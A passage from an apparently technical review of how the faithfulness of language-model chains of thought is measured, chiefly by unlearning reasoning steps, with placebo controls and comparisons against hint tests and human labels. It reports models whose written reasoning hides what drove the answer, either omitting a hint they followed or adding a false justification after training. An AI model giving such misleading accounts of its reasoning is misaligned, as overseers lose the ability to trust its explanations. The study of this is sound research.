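| LLaMA-3-8B | 7 / 40 | 9 / 44 | 7 / 29 | 16 / 31 | 15 / 69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13 / 64 | 23 / 69 | 22 / 65 | 23 / 71 | 26 / 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 / 40 | 9 / 60 | 23 / 45 | 16 / 48 | 19 / 44 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 / 39 | 5 / 46 | 17 / 54 | 14 / 22 | 24 / 29 |

On average, chance accounts for about 15 points of a score of 50. Phi-3-mini's score on TruthfulQA is barely above the chance estimate, partly because its chains there have about ten steps and each step is another opportunity for the answer to change.

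The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Chance changes are probably not independent, because many different updates may change the answer to a question when the model's options are nearly tied. In the extreme case, the answers to the same few questions would change after every step, and the chance rate for LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA would be only 4.3%.

The timing of the checks, by contrast, raises the estimated chance rate. Tutek and colleagues average specificity over all five updates for a step, but the hard score counts a change after any one of them. If the damage grew steadily with each update, the damage after the fifth would be five thirds of the average. The chance rate would then be about 25% for LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA and 6% for Phi-3-mini on ARC-Challenge. For Phi-3-mini on TruthfulQA it would be 36%, which is more than the reported score.

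The two sets of questions also differ. The hard score covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, and the held-out set has no such restriction. The held-out set may therefore contain more questions on which the model is unsure, which would make the chance estimate too high.

### Comparing single steps

Comparing single steps requires no assumption about independence. For LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, unlearning a step changed the answer to the question it came from in 14.3% of cases and the answer to a held-out question in 4.3%. For Phi-3-mini on ARC-Challenge, the figures were 16.2% and 0.5%. Across the four datasets with published step-level rates, an answer was 3 to 35 times as likely to change when the unlearned step came from the same question.

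Part of this gap may again come from counting a change after any of the five updates. The probability that a held-out answer changes at least once in five updates can't exceed five times the average rate per update. Even if we assume this maximum for the held-out questions, the target questions changed more often in 13 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions are LLaMA-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA, and Mistral-7B on Sports.

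Damage spread evenly over all questions therefore cannot explain most of FUR's results. The updates had a stronger effect on the question the step came from. We would expect this if the model had used the step, but also if the damage was greatest close to the training text.

Sun and colleagues propose a score that avoids the accumulation over steps. They call it $\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{cont}}$, and it is the proportion of steps in a chain whose unlearning changes the answer:

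$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{cont}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\bigl[y \neq y^{(i)*}\bigr]$$

With a specificity of 97% and eight steps, chance alone would give a hard score of about 22%, but an average $\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{cont}}$ of only 3%. Sun and colleagues read a larger $\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{cont}}$ as a more faithful chain. But if the top answers are nearly tied and the model's choice changes after every update, $\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{cont}}$ reaches its maximum of 1, even if the steps had nothing to do with the answer. When the model relies on particular facts, some steps should matter and others, such as a sentence that only repeats the question, should have no effect.

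### Why the target question is the most exposed

The mathematics of a weight update explains why damage should be concentrated on the target question. FUR changes the second weight matrix $W$ in each multilayer perceptron. At position $p$ in the training text, this matrix multiplies a vector $k_p$. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. One plain gradient update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

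$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_p g_p\, k_p^{\top}$$

When the altered model later processes another text and the matrix receives a vector $k$, its output changes by

$$\Delta W\, k = -\eta \sum_p g_p\,(k_p \cdot k)$$

The disturbance thus depends on the dot products between the new vector and the vectors from the training text. Suppose all these vectors have length 1 and only one position matters. A text that produces the same vector gets the full change, while a text whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it gets a fifth of the change. (Common training algorithms rescale the update, so the formula is only a guide.)

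The training text for a reasoning step begins with the question and its answer options. The step's tokens attend to both, so the sum includes the question's positions. The direct-answer prompt begins with the same question and options, and if the opening format is also the same, the original model computes identical vectors at those positions. The first update therefore affects the target question at full strength, even when the unlearned step is irrelevant to its answer. Held-out questions usually share only the prompt format and some vocabulary with that text.

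The retain set widens this difference because its steps come from the same dataset as the held-out questions. The penalty on changed predictions therefore protects the kind of text used to measure specificity, but not other facts about sound or other questions about the Moon, unless one of the four retained steps mentions them.

The questions in Sports share more knowledge, so Tutek and colleagues suspect that specificity is too strict a measure there. That is plausible, but collateral damage would also spread most easily between similar questions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to mark in advance which held-out questions depend on the unlearned fact and check whether only those answers changed.

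### Answers that change after almost no unlearning

Tutek and colleagues also published the results they used to choose learning rates, and these indicate how fragile some answers are. At the lowest rate for LLaMA-3-8B, average efficacy was below 1%, so the target steps remained almost as probable as before. Even so, the hard score was 6.7% on ARC-Challenge (two of 30 questions), 3.3% on OpenBookQA (one of 30) and 10% on Sports (three of 30).

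With LLaMA-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, an efficacy of 2% was enough to change the answer to four of 30 questions. None of the held-out answers changed, so specificity was 100%.

Such a small update is unlikely to have removed a fact. These answers were probably almost tied from the start. Slightly weakening a fact the model does use could also change an answer that was nearly tied, so the changes are not necessarily false positives, but they are weak evidence about any particular step.

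The models' accuracy is another reason for caution. LLaMA-3.2-3B has a hard score of 65% on Sports, but without a chain of thought it answers only 50% of the questions correctly, which is what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. This makes it doubtful that knowledge about sport determines the model's answers. It doesn't prove that the answers are unstable, because a model that nearly always answers "Yes" could be confident and still be wrong half the time. Phi-3-mini on ARC-Challenge is a much better case for FUR, because the model is right 91% of the time without reasoning and almost no held-out answers change.

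Researchers could reduce the problem by recording each answer's original probability and reporting the score separately for confident and uncertain answers. If the hard score were much lower among answers with an original probability above, say, 90%, fragile answers would explain much of the overall score.

### The correlation between efficacy and faithfulness

Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.889 between average efficacy and the hard score (0.933 in an earlier version of the study). They conclude that the chains are generally faithful, since stronger unlearning changes more answers. They argue that the training must reach information that matters for the prediction, or the prediction would not change.

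That last step assumes what is in dispute, because a stronger update also does more damage, and damage can change the prediction too. A high correlation is therefore expected under both explanations. The results at individual learning rates are more informative, because efficacy and damage do not always rise together. The table shows these results for LLaMA-3-8B, with 30 questions from each dataset. Each cell gives efficacy, specificity and the hard score in per cent.

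| Learning rate | OpenBookQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.6 / 97.4 / 3.3 | not reported |
| 0.000003 | 4.4 / 97.5 / 6.7 | 4.6 / 99.2 / 6.7 |
| 0.000005 | 15.2 / 97.5 / 16.7 | 16.0 / 98.2 / 10.0 |
| 0.00001 | 37.0 / 97.2 / 43.3 | 39.4 / 94.8 / 33.3 |
| 0.00003 | 68.0 / 87.6 / 73.3 | 69.5 / 78.9 / 86.7 |
| 0.00005 | not reported | 77.0 / 67.4 / 90.0 |
| 0.0001 | not reported | 80.6 / 59.5 / 96.7 |

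On OpenBookQA, the hard score rose from 3.3% to 43.3% over the four lowest rates while specificity stayed at about 97%, so something other than general damage must have caused the rise. LLaMA-3.2-3B shows the same pattern on ARC-Challenge, where the hard score rose from 10% to 76.7% and specificity stayed between 97.0% and 97.7%. These results are the best evidence in the study that the updates act on something specific to the target question.

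At the higher rates, the results no longer show whether the chains are faithful, although they help produce the high correlation. At the highest rate on StrategyQA, 97% of the chains count as faithful, but about 40% of the held-out answers also changed. On a yes-or-no dataset, a specificity of 50% would mean that the new answers match the old ones no more often than coin tosses would. Phi-3-mini reached a hard score of 93% on OpenBookQA at a rate that changed half of the held-out answers.

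The correlation is therefore evidence against general damage only where specificity is stable, and even there local damage remains possible. Where specificity falls, the correlation cannot show whether the answer changed because the model was damaged or because it had used the step. A more useful analysis would compare steps from the same question at the same learning rate, and test whether those with higher efficacy change the answer more often when the weight changes are equally large.

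Stronger unlearning currently damages the model. Tutek and colleagues expect more precise unlearning methods to remove this limit, which would allow higher efficacy at the same specificity. Researchers would still need to measure precision close to the target question, because specificity on other questions is weak evidence of precision there.

### When different updates change the same answers

Another result has the same two interpretations. To save memory, Tutek and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small adjustment added to a weight matrix instead of changing all the matrix's numbers freely. The adjustment has a limited rank, so it can act in only a few independent directions. They tested ranks of 8, 32 and 128 with the two LLaMA models, on 30 questions each from Sports and StrategyQA.

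LoRA's hard scores matched or exceeded those of full training. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, every variant changed the answers to exactly the same questions. Tutek and colleagues suggest that the model may store the relevant knowledge in a few directions, which even the smallest adjustment can reach.

The agreement shows that the changed answers are not random noise. But the same nearly tied answers would also change each time, because their fragility is a property of the question and the original model. Different methods of unlearning the same steps therefore can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to unlearn something irrelevant on the same 30 questions. If the same answers changed again, fragility would be the better explanation.

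### How small losses disappear in MMLU scores

The MMLU accuracy after unlearning is evidence against large losses, but it can hide small ones. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the fall from 63.9% to 63.8% for LLaMA-3-8B corresponds to a net loss of about 14 correct answers. An update could erase most of what a model knows about sound and lower the score by no more than that.

Accuracy also shows only the net change in correct answers. If 200 answers went from right to wrong and 190 from wrong to right, the score would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, although 390 answers had changed. Specificity counts every changed answer, so it would include all 390.

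The averages can also hide a single damaging update. Tutek and colleagues ran MMLU after unlearning about 50 steps for each model and dataset. If one of the 50 updates had lowered accuracy by 5 points and the others had left it unchanged, the average would have fallen by 0.1 points, as much as it did for LLaMA-3-8B.

Specificity is similarly limited as a check on a single result. Even if none of the 20 held-out answers changes after an update, the true rate of change for such questions could be as high as 14%, since at that rate all 20 would stay unchanged about one time in 20. An update can therefore get a perfect result on the held-out set and still do considerable damage, even to distant questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the same efficacy and specificity checks and averages specificity in the same way, so its FUR results have the same limits.

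### Unlearning something that should not matter

A placebo, like those used in patching, tests the rival explanation more directly. The researcher unlearns content the answer does not depend on and checks how often the answer changes anyway.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content also shifts the scores. A high FUR score alone therefore does not establish that the content of the steps mattered. The relevant comparison is between the score for the real steps and the score for the placebo content.

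Different placebos test different versions of the rival explanation. For the Moon question, a researcher could use the following ones.

| Unlearned text | What it has in common with the real step | Likely explanation if the answer changes equally often |
|---|---|---|
| "The Amazon flows through Brazil", placed after the Moon question | The question and the size of the update | Any training on this question disturbs the answer |
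| "The Moon goes round the Earth about once a month" | The question, the topic and the size of the update | The update damages knowledge about the Moon |
| The words of the real step in random order | The question, the words and the size of the update | Making these words less likely is enough |
| A step from another question, in its own context | Natural wording and the size of the update | The answer is fragile and changes after almost any update |

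The second placebo is probably the most useful for ordinary steps, because it disturbs the weights in nearly the same place as the real step does. Experimenters still need to check that the model doesn't use the placebo fact. The length of a month clearly has no bearing on this question about sound, but in other cases it may be harder to tell whether the fact is relevant.

Using the same training settings for the placebo and the real step may not make their updates the same size. When training lowers the log-probability of a word with probability $p$, the gradient on that word's score before conversion to a probability is proportional to $1 - p$. This value is 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for a word with a probability of 0.01. A sentence about the Amazon would be very surprising after a question about the Moon, so unlearning it with the same learning rate and five updates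 could change the weights far more than unlearning the real step does. The placebo would then make FUR look worse than it is.

Researchers can avoid this by having the model write the irrelevant sentence itself, so that its wording is about as probable as that of the real step. They should also match the two on length and efficacy, and compare how far the weights moved. If they match only efficacy, an irrelevant sentence that is hard to unlearn may need a larger change to the weights. To match efficacy more closely, they can choose the update at which each pair's efficacies are closest, since FUR already measures efficacy after every update.

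### Correcting the score

Let $f$ be the share of chains for which unlearning the real steps changes the answer, and $q$ the share for which unlearning an equal number of placebo steps does. The numbers must match because, under the hard score, longer chains have more chances to register a changed answer.

The simplest correction is $f - q$, for example 40% − 15% = 25%. This is a lower bound if the real steps cause chance changes at the same rate as the placebo does. The true share may be higher, because some of the answers that change by chance might also have changed through the loss of the fact. If the two causes are independent, the estimate is

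$$g = \frac{f - q}{1 - q} = \frac{0.40 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.29$$

The earlier held-out estimates give an idea of how much the correction could matter, though a real placebo on the target questions would probably give higher values of $q$. For Phi-3-mini on ARC-Challenge, simple subtraction would lower the hard score from 39% to 35%, which would hardly change the conclusion. The score would fall from 31% to 15% for LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, and from 29% to about 5% for Phi-3-mini on TruthfulQA.

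These corrections apply to a whole set of chains and do not identify which individual chains are faithful. For that, the researcher has to run both tests on each question. Imagine the following results for 100 questions:

| | Placebo changes the answer | Placebo does not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real step changes the answer | 12 | 28 |
| Real step does not change the answer | 3 | 57 |

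The overall rates are again 40% and 15%. The 12 questions whose answers change in both cases provide little evidence about the reasoning, because these answers may be fragile. The 28 questions whose answers change only with the real steps are the best candidates for faithful chains. Because 3 answers change only with the placebo, a few of the 28 may also be accidents.

FUR's soft scores allow a partial check of this kind. A negative score means that the answer became more probable after unlearning the step. The step may have counted against the answer, but random disturbance would also raise the answer's probability in some cases. If large increases were nearly as common as large decreases among answers with an initial probability near 50%, random disturbance would be a serious possibility.

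### Questions close to the target

Placebos show how often other updates change the answer. Researchers can also examine the altered model to find out what it has lost. Efficacy is too narrow for this, because it measures only the probability of the step in its original wording and context. A model could become less likely to write "Sound needs air" and still retain that fact.

A better test would evaluate the altered model on several related questions, all of which the original model answers correctly. Otherwise, a mistake would be weak evidence that the alteration caused it.

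| Question for the altered model | Correct answer | If the model has lost only the fact about sound |
|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through empty space? | No | The answer should change |
| Can a person hear an alarm clock inside a jar without air? | No | The answer should change |
| Does the Moon have enough air to breathe? | No | The answer should stay the same |
| Can an astronaut on the Moon see a lamp ten metres away? | Yes | The answer should stay the same |

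The first two questions test whether the unlearning removed the knowledge or only the wording. If both answers stay the same, the model still has the fact, so losing the fact can't explain the new answer to the Moon question.

The other two questions test for nearby damage. The one about the lamp is especially useful because its wording is almost the same as the original's, so the update should disturb it almost as much. But it would not detect a general shift towards "Yes", since its correct answer is "Yes". The question about breathing can detect that shift because its correct answer is "No". A full test would need several questions of each kind, with the answers balanced between "Yes" and "No".

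Finally, the researcher could try to undo the loss by putting the fact into the prompt. If the altered model answers "No" again when told that sound needs air, this fits the explanation that it had lost the fact, but doesn't prove it. A strong hint might lead to "No" whatever the update had damaged, so the researcher should also try an irrelevant fact about the Moon, which should not restore the answer. If the model still answers "Yes" with the right fact in the prompt, the update has probably damaged something else that the answer needs, such as the knowledge that the Moon has no air.

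## Whether tests with different weaknesses agree

Placebos and related questions make a single test more reliable. Researchers can also run different tests on the same chain of thought and compare the results. FUR, for instance, classed more chains as faithful on average than the added-mistakes test did. The averages don't show whether the two tests classed the same chains as faithful, which researchers need to know when they combine the tests.

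### When a second test adds evidence

Suppose half of all chains are faithful. Two tests each give a positive result for 60% of the faithful chains and, by mistake, for 20% of the unfaithful ones. After one positive result, the odds that a chain is faithful are 0.6 to 0.2, or 3 to 1. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, two positive results raise the odds to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.2} = 9$$

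or 9 to 1. If the tests always give the same result, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

Text edits and FUR have some separate weaknesses. Unnatural wording can distort the results of text edits, and damaged weights can distort those of FUR. But both tests measure whether the model's answer changes, and either may change it if the top answers were nearly tied from the start. On such a question, agreement between the tests is weak evidence.

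When two tests disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Suppose the answer to the Moon question stays "No" when dots replace the chain of thought, but changes when the model unlearns that sound needs air. Both results could be correct, because the model may have used the fact without needing to read it in the chain of thought.

Researchers also have to decide what to do when the two tests disagree. In this example, if the tests' errors are unrelated, accepting a chain as faithful when either test is positive raises the share of unfaithful chains accepted from 20% to 36%. Requiring both to be positive lowers that share to 4%, but also rejects 64% of the faithful chains.

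### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies FUR and the filler test to chains that a third test, the hint test, had labelled unfaithful. In the hint test, researchers add a hint to the question that points to an answer the model had not chosen. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, or it may put the answer in metadata or mark it with black squares. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its chain doesn't acknowledge the hint's influence, the test labels the chain unfaithful. With three small models, at least 80% of the chains that accompanied a switch received this label.

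The table shows how many of these chains the other tests classed as faithful, totaled across all datasets and hints. The totals exclude chains that a test could not assess.

| Model | Filler test | FUR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not tested |
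| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not tested |

The rates vary widely within these totals. For Gemma, FUR's rate was 0% on StrategyQA with the professor hint and 55% on ARC-Easy with black squares. FUR could assess only 122 of Llama-3-8B's 2,503 chains, largely because many were empty or degenerate.

The paper argues that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, which is a reasonable distinction. The hint test checks whether the chain leaves out an influence, while FUR checks whether the knowledge in the chain matters to the answer. A chain can state a fact the model relied on and still omit the professor's hint.

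The filler test and FUR apply to largely different chains, so their results are less convincing as two independent confirmations of faithfulness. FUR requires the model to give the same answer with and without its chain. The filler test is positive when replacing the chain with "..." changes the answer, and answering after "..." is almost the same as answering without a chain. A chain that passes the filler test will therefore often be unsuitable for FUR. The counts for Llama-3.2-3B fit this, since the 302 chains that passed the filler test and the 400 suitable for FUR nearly add up to the total of 745. But for Gemma on ARC-Easy with the professor hint, at least 61 chains belonged to both groups.

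A researcher who accepts a positive result from either test would therefore give most chains two chances to count as faithful. The filler test is positive if the answer changes without the chain, and if the answer stays the same, unlearning may still change it. Under this rule, up to 81% of the chains for Llama-3.2-3B could count as faithful.

Fragile answers may also inflate the FUR rates. On OpenBookQA with the professor hint, FUR classed 32 of 34 chains (94%) from Llama-3.2-3B and 13 of 15 (87%) from Llama-3-8B as faithful. Tutek and colleagues had found 69% and 44% for the same models and dataset without hints. The questions differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a model that chose an answer only because of a hint may return to the answer it gave without the hint after a small disturbance. Researchers could check how many of the changed answers match the model's answers without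 the hint, and repeat the test by unlearning the kind of irrelevant content that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used.

General damage is also a concern for Gemma. Its specificity on ARC-Easy with the professor and metadata hints was about 93%, below the 95% the researchers required when choosing the learning rate. At that specificity, a five-step chain would pass by chance about 30% of the time if changes were independent. The reported rates were 34% and 29%. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenBookQA, specificity was 98 to 99%, so damage spread evenly over all questions can't explain its high rates.

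The paper also includes a test that does not change the weights. It takes the chain the model wrote when given the hint, places it after the question without the hint, and measures how the probability of the hinted answer changes. With the professor hint, these chains had a significant effect for all three small models on every dataset. Neither unlearning damage nor unnatural wording can explain this. However, if a chain ends by naming its answer, as the printed examples do, the model may simply copy it. The result is therefore better evidence that the chain affects the answer than that the reasons in it do.

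### Training for one kind of faithfulness

To see how contextual and parametric faithfulness are related, Sun and colleagues trained models to improve one and measured the other. They used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA, a set of logic problems.

For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought and scored them with one test, either a text edit or the version of FUR that measures the share of influential steps. They then trained the model either with supervised fine-tuning, to make the highest-scoring chain more likely, or with direct preference optimization (DPO), to make the model prefer the highest-scoring chain to the lowest-scoring one. They evaluated the trained model with all the tests, including CC-SHAP, which was too slow to use for training.

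Training on a text edit raised the FUR score in 40 of 48 cases, or 83%. Training on FUR raised the contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, or 85% overall. Sun and colleagues describe the relationship as positive but asymmetric and recommend parametric faithfulness as the more reliable training target.

The counts hardly support an asymmetry. The 85% figure leaves out one Llama run on LogiQA because its contextual scores were exceptionally poor. Including it gives 48 of 60 cases, or 80%. The 60 cases also include CC-SHAP, which has no counterpart in the other direction. On the four text edits alone, training on FUR helped in 36 of 48 cases, compared with 40 of 48 in the other direction.

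The size of the improvement depends on the training target. On LogiQA, training on the filler test improved the FUR score about 79% as much as training on FUR directly, while training on truncation improved it about 23% as much. The text edits also conflicted with one another. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a good paraphrasing score requires the answer to stay the same, while the other edits reward a changed answer.

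The filler test had the strongest effect on FUR on both datasets, possibly for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. The filler score is the answer's probability with the chain minus its probability with filler, so it rises when the model is less sure without its reasoning. FUR also tests the answer the model gives without reasoning, and an unsure answer changes more easily. Training that made direct answers less certain would therefore raise both scores. Selecting chains doesn't directly reward this uncertainty, because all 40 chains belong to the same question, but the training could still cause it as a side effect. Measuring the confidence of direct answers before and after training would test this explanation.

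Sun and colleagues also listed the 20 individual chains that improved most on each test, using Qwen2.5-7B on 100 OpenBookQA questions. The FUR list shared only one to three cases with the list for each text edit. We would expect about one by chance if all the lists came from the same 400 cases (100 questions under four trained versions of the model). The average scores can rise together even though the tests respond to different chains.

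Some improvements also reflect better agreement between the written reasoning and the answer. When Qwen was asked which wheel would stop a car fastest, its reasoning favored dry brake pads, but its answer was wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but its reasoning now included the false claim that water increases friction. The truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning supports the answer much better, but this doesn't establish that the false claim was the model's original reason for choosing wet pads. Sun and colleagues accordingly say they measure how far the tests agree under training, and do not claim to verify the tests themselves.

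### Known answers made by editing a model

Agreement between tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew which chains of thought were faithful. Zaman and Srivastava tried to provide cases where this is known, with a benchmark whose models treat Berlin or London as the capital of France.

The location of the false fact affects which tests can do well. In the main experiments, the false fact was in the prompt and the weights were unchanged. FUR removes knowledge from the weights, so it can't delete a sentence from the prompt. If the model can still read that Berlin is the capital, its answer may stay the same no matter how well the unlearning worked.

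Editing the fact into the weights would suit FUR better, but it brings back the problem of collateral damage. An edit meant to teach the model about Berlin may mainly make "Paris" less likely in sentences about the French capital. The model would then answer "No" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" without using the new fact, and the benchmark would wrongly count the explanation about Berlin as faithful.

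The edit may also store the fact in an unusual way. Common editing methods such as MEMIT change the second weight matrix in multilayer perceptrons, the same kind of matrix that FUR trains. A recently inserted fact might be easier to unlearn than one learned in ordinary training, so FUR could do well on the benchmark but less well on natural chains.

Researchers could reduce these problems by checking the edited model before using it as a standard. The edited model should name Berlin when asked for the capital, use that answer when responding to related questions, and answer unrelated questions as before. Researchers could also insert the same fact through the prompt and through the weights. A test that ranks the explanations correctly in both versions is less likely to depend on the side effects of either method.

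### Human labels and hints as standards

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares tests with human judgments instead. It uses FaithCoT-Bench, which contains 1,304 human-labelled chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. One of the tests deletes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. A large average change is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

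On 633 chains from the two open models, this test had an AUROC of 0.349, well below chance, meaning it tended to give higher scores to the chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a deleted step again, so its answer hardly changes. This is the reconstruction objection, and the result is evidence that reconstruction can reverse the test's ranking of faithful and unfaithful chains.

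The human labels are also open to doubt, because annotators can read the chain but can't observe the computation. They may have confused bad reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since 69% of the chains they labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers, and predicting "unfaithful" for every wrong answer gives an AUROC of about 0.70. But this can't fully explain the reversal, which was at least as strong among correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.333.

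Angdembay and colleagues also made a standard that needs no annotators. They gave a model hints towards the correct answers to problems it had got wrong, and labelled a chain unfaithful if the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. They used chains from problems the model had solved without help as the faithful examples. The deletion test again scored below chance, at 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

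This standard has weaknesses. When the researchers asked the same questions again without a hint, the models solved 59% of them, so random sampling could explain many of the switches. The faithful examples also come from problems the model could already solve, where deleting a step should matter less. The researchers acknowledge both points and read the result mainly as support for their explanation of the reversal.

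They did not test FUR or activation patching, so their results don't show whether internal interventions avoid the reversal. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On 144 wrong answers from Llama, the probe's scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with those of GPT-4o-mini, which judged the written chains. Combining the two gave a modest but significant improvement over GPT-4o-mini alone, as we would expect from two sources of evidence with largely unrelated errors. Because a probe doesn't change activations, it avoids creating unnatural ones, but it also can't establish which information produced the answer.

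### Easy and hard tasks

Task difficulty affects which tests are informative. Jia and Mu repeated their experiment with altered reasoning steps on Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the error led to a wrong answer, followed by the model's ordinary accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
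| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 / 86.5 | 22.3 / 74.8 | 40.9 / 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 / 55.3 | 62.8 / 40.8 | 65.5 / 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 / 38.5 | 2.7 / 52.4 | 16.8 / 20.2 |

For Gemma, Llama and the reasoning model, the answer depended more on the written text when the task was harder for the model. The reasoning model resisted errors much better than the others. Its training may have taught it to check its work, but Jia and Mu also kept only its longer chains, which may have changed the mix of questions.

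The evidence from inside Gemma was less clear. Probes predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether an error would carry through, but most of the labels came from another language model. In a smaller check with 198 human labels, a probe for whether the model would silently pass over the error was 66.7% accurate, compared with 60.6% for always guessing that it would. The probe beat this guess by 21 percentage points on MMLU, matched it on GSM8K, and did 6 points worse on BIG-Bench Hard. It was therefore least reliable on the benchmark where the text had the strongest effect, though its training data contained too many GSM8K examples.

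Jia and Mu also tried to control the behaviour by adding vectors to the activations. Adding one direction at a time had no effect in 11,556 generations. Adding eight directions at the highest strength changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the error had carried through. A probe can therefore predict a behaviour without identifying a direction that controls it. The behaviour may still have an internal cause, because the added vectors may have missed the relevant mechanism or pushed the activations outside their natural range.

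These results suggest why text edits and FUR may seldom confirm each other. On an easy question, the model can often answer without its chain, so FUR applies, but a text edit is likely to have no effect because the model can reconstruct the missing step. On a hard question, a text edit is more likely to change the answer, but the model may not reach the same answer without its reasoning, and then FUR doesn't apply. None of these studies ran both tests on questions of graded difficulty, which would show how much the tests overlap.

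### Evidence from larger models

No result here covers a large current reasoning model. The unlearning tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu's steering experiments used one with 9 billion. The largest models in these studies are Qwen-3-32B in its reasoning mode and a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers tested these two models with hints and changes to the text and read some of their activations, but did not patch those activations or unlearn any reasoning steps. The human-labelled benchmark includes GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but outsiders can't access their weights or activations.

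Computing time is one obstacle. Sun and colleagues report that FUR took about 20 minutes per question on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for the filler test. The chains in Bogdan and colleagues' attention experiments averaged 144 sentences. A chain of that length would require 144 unlearning runs, each on a larger model than those tested so far.
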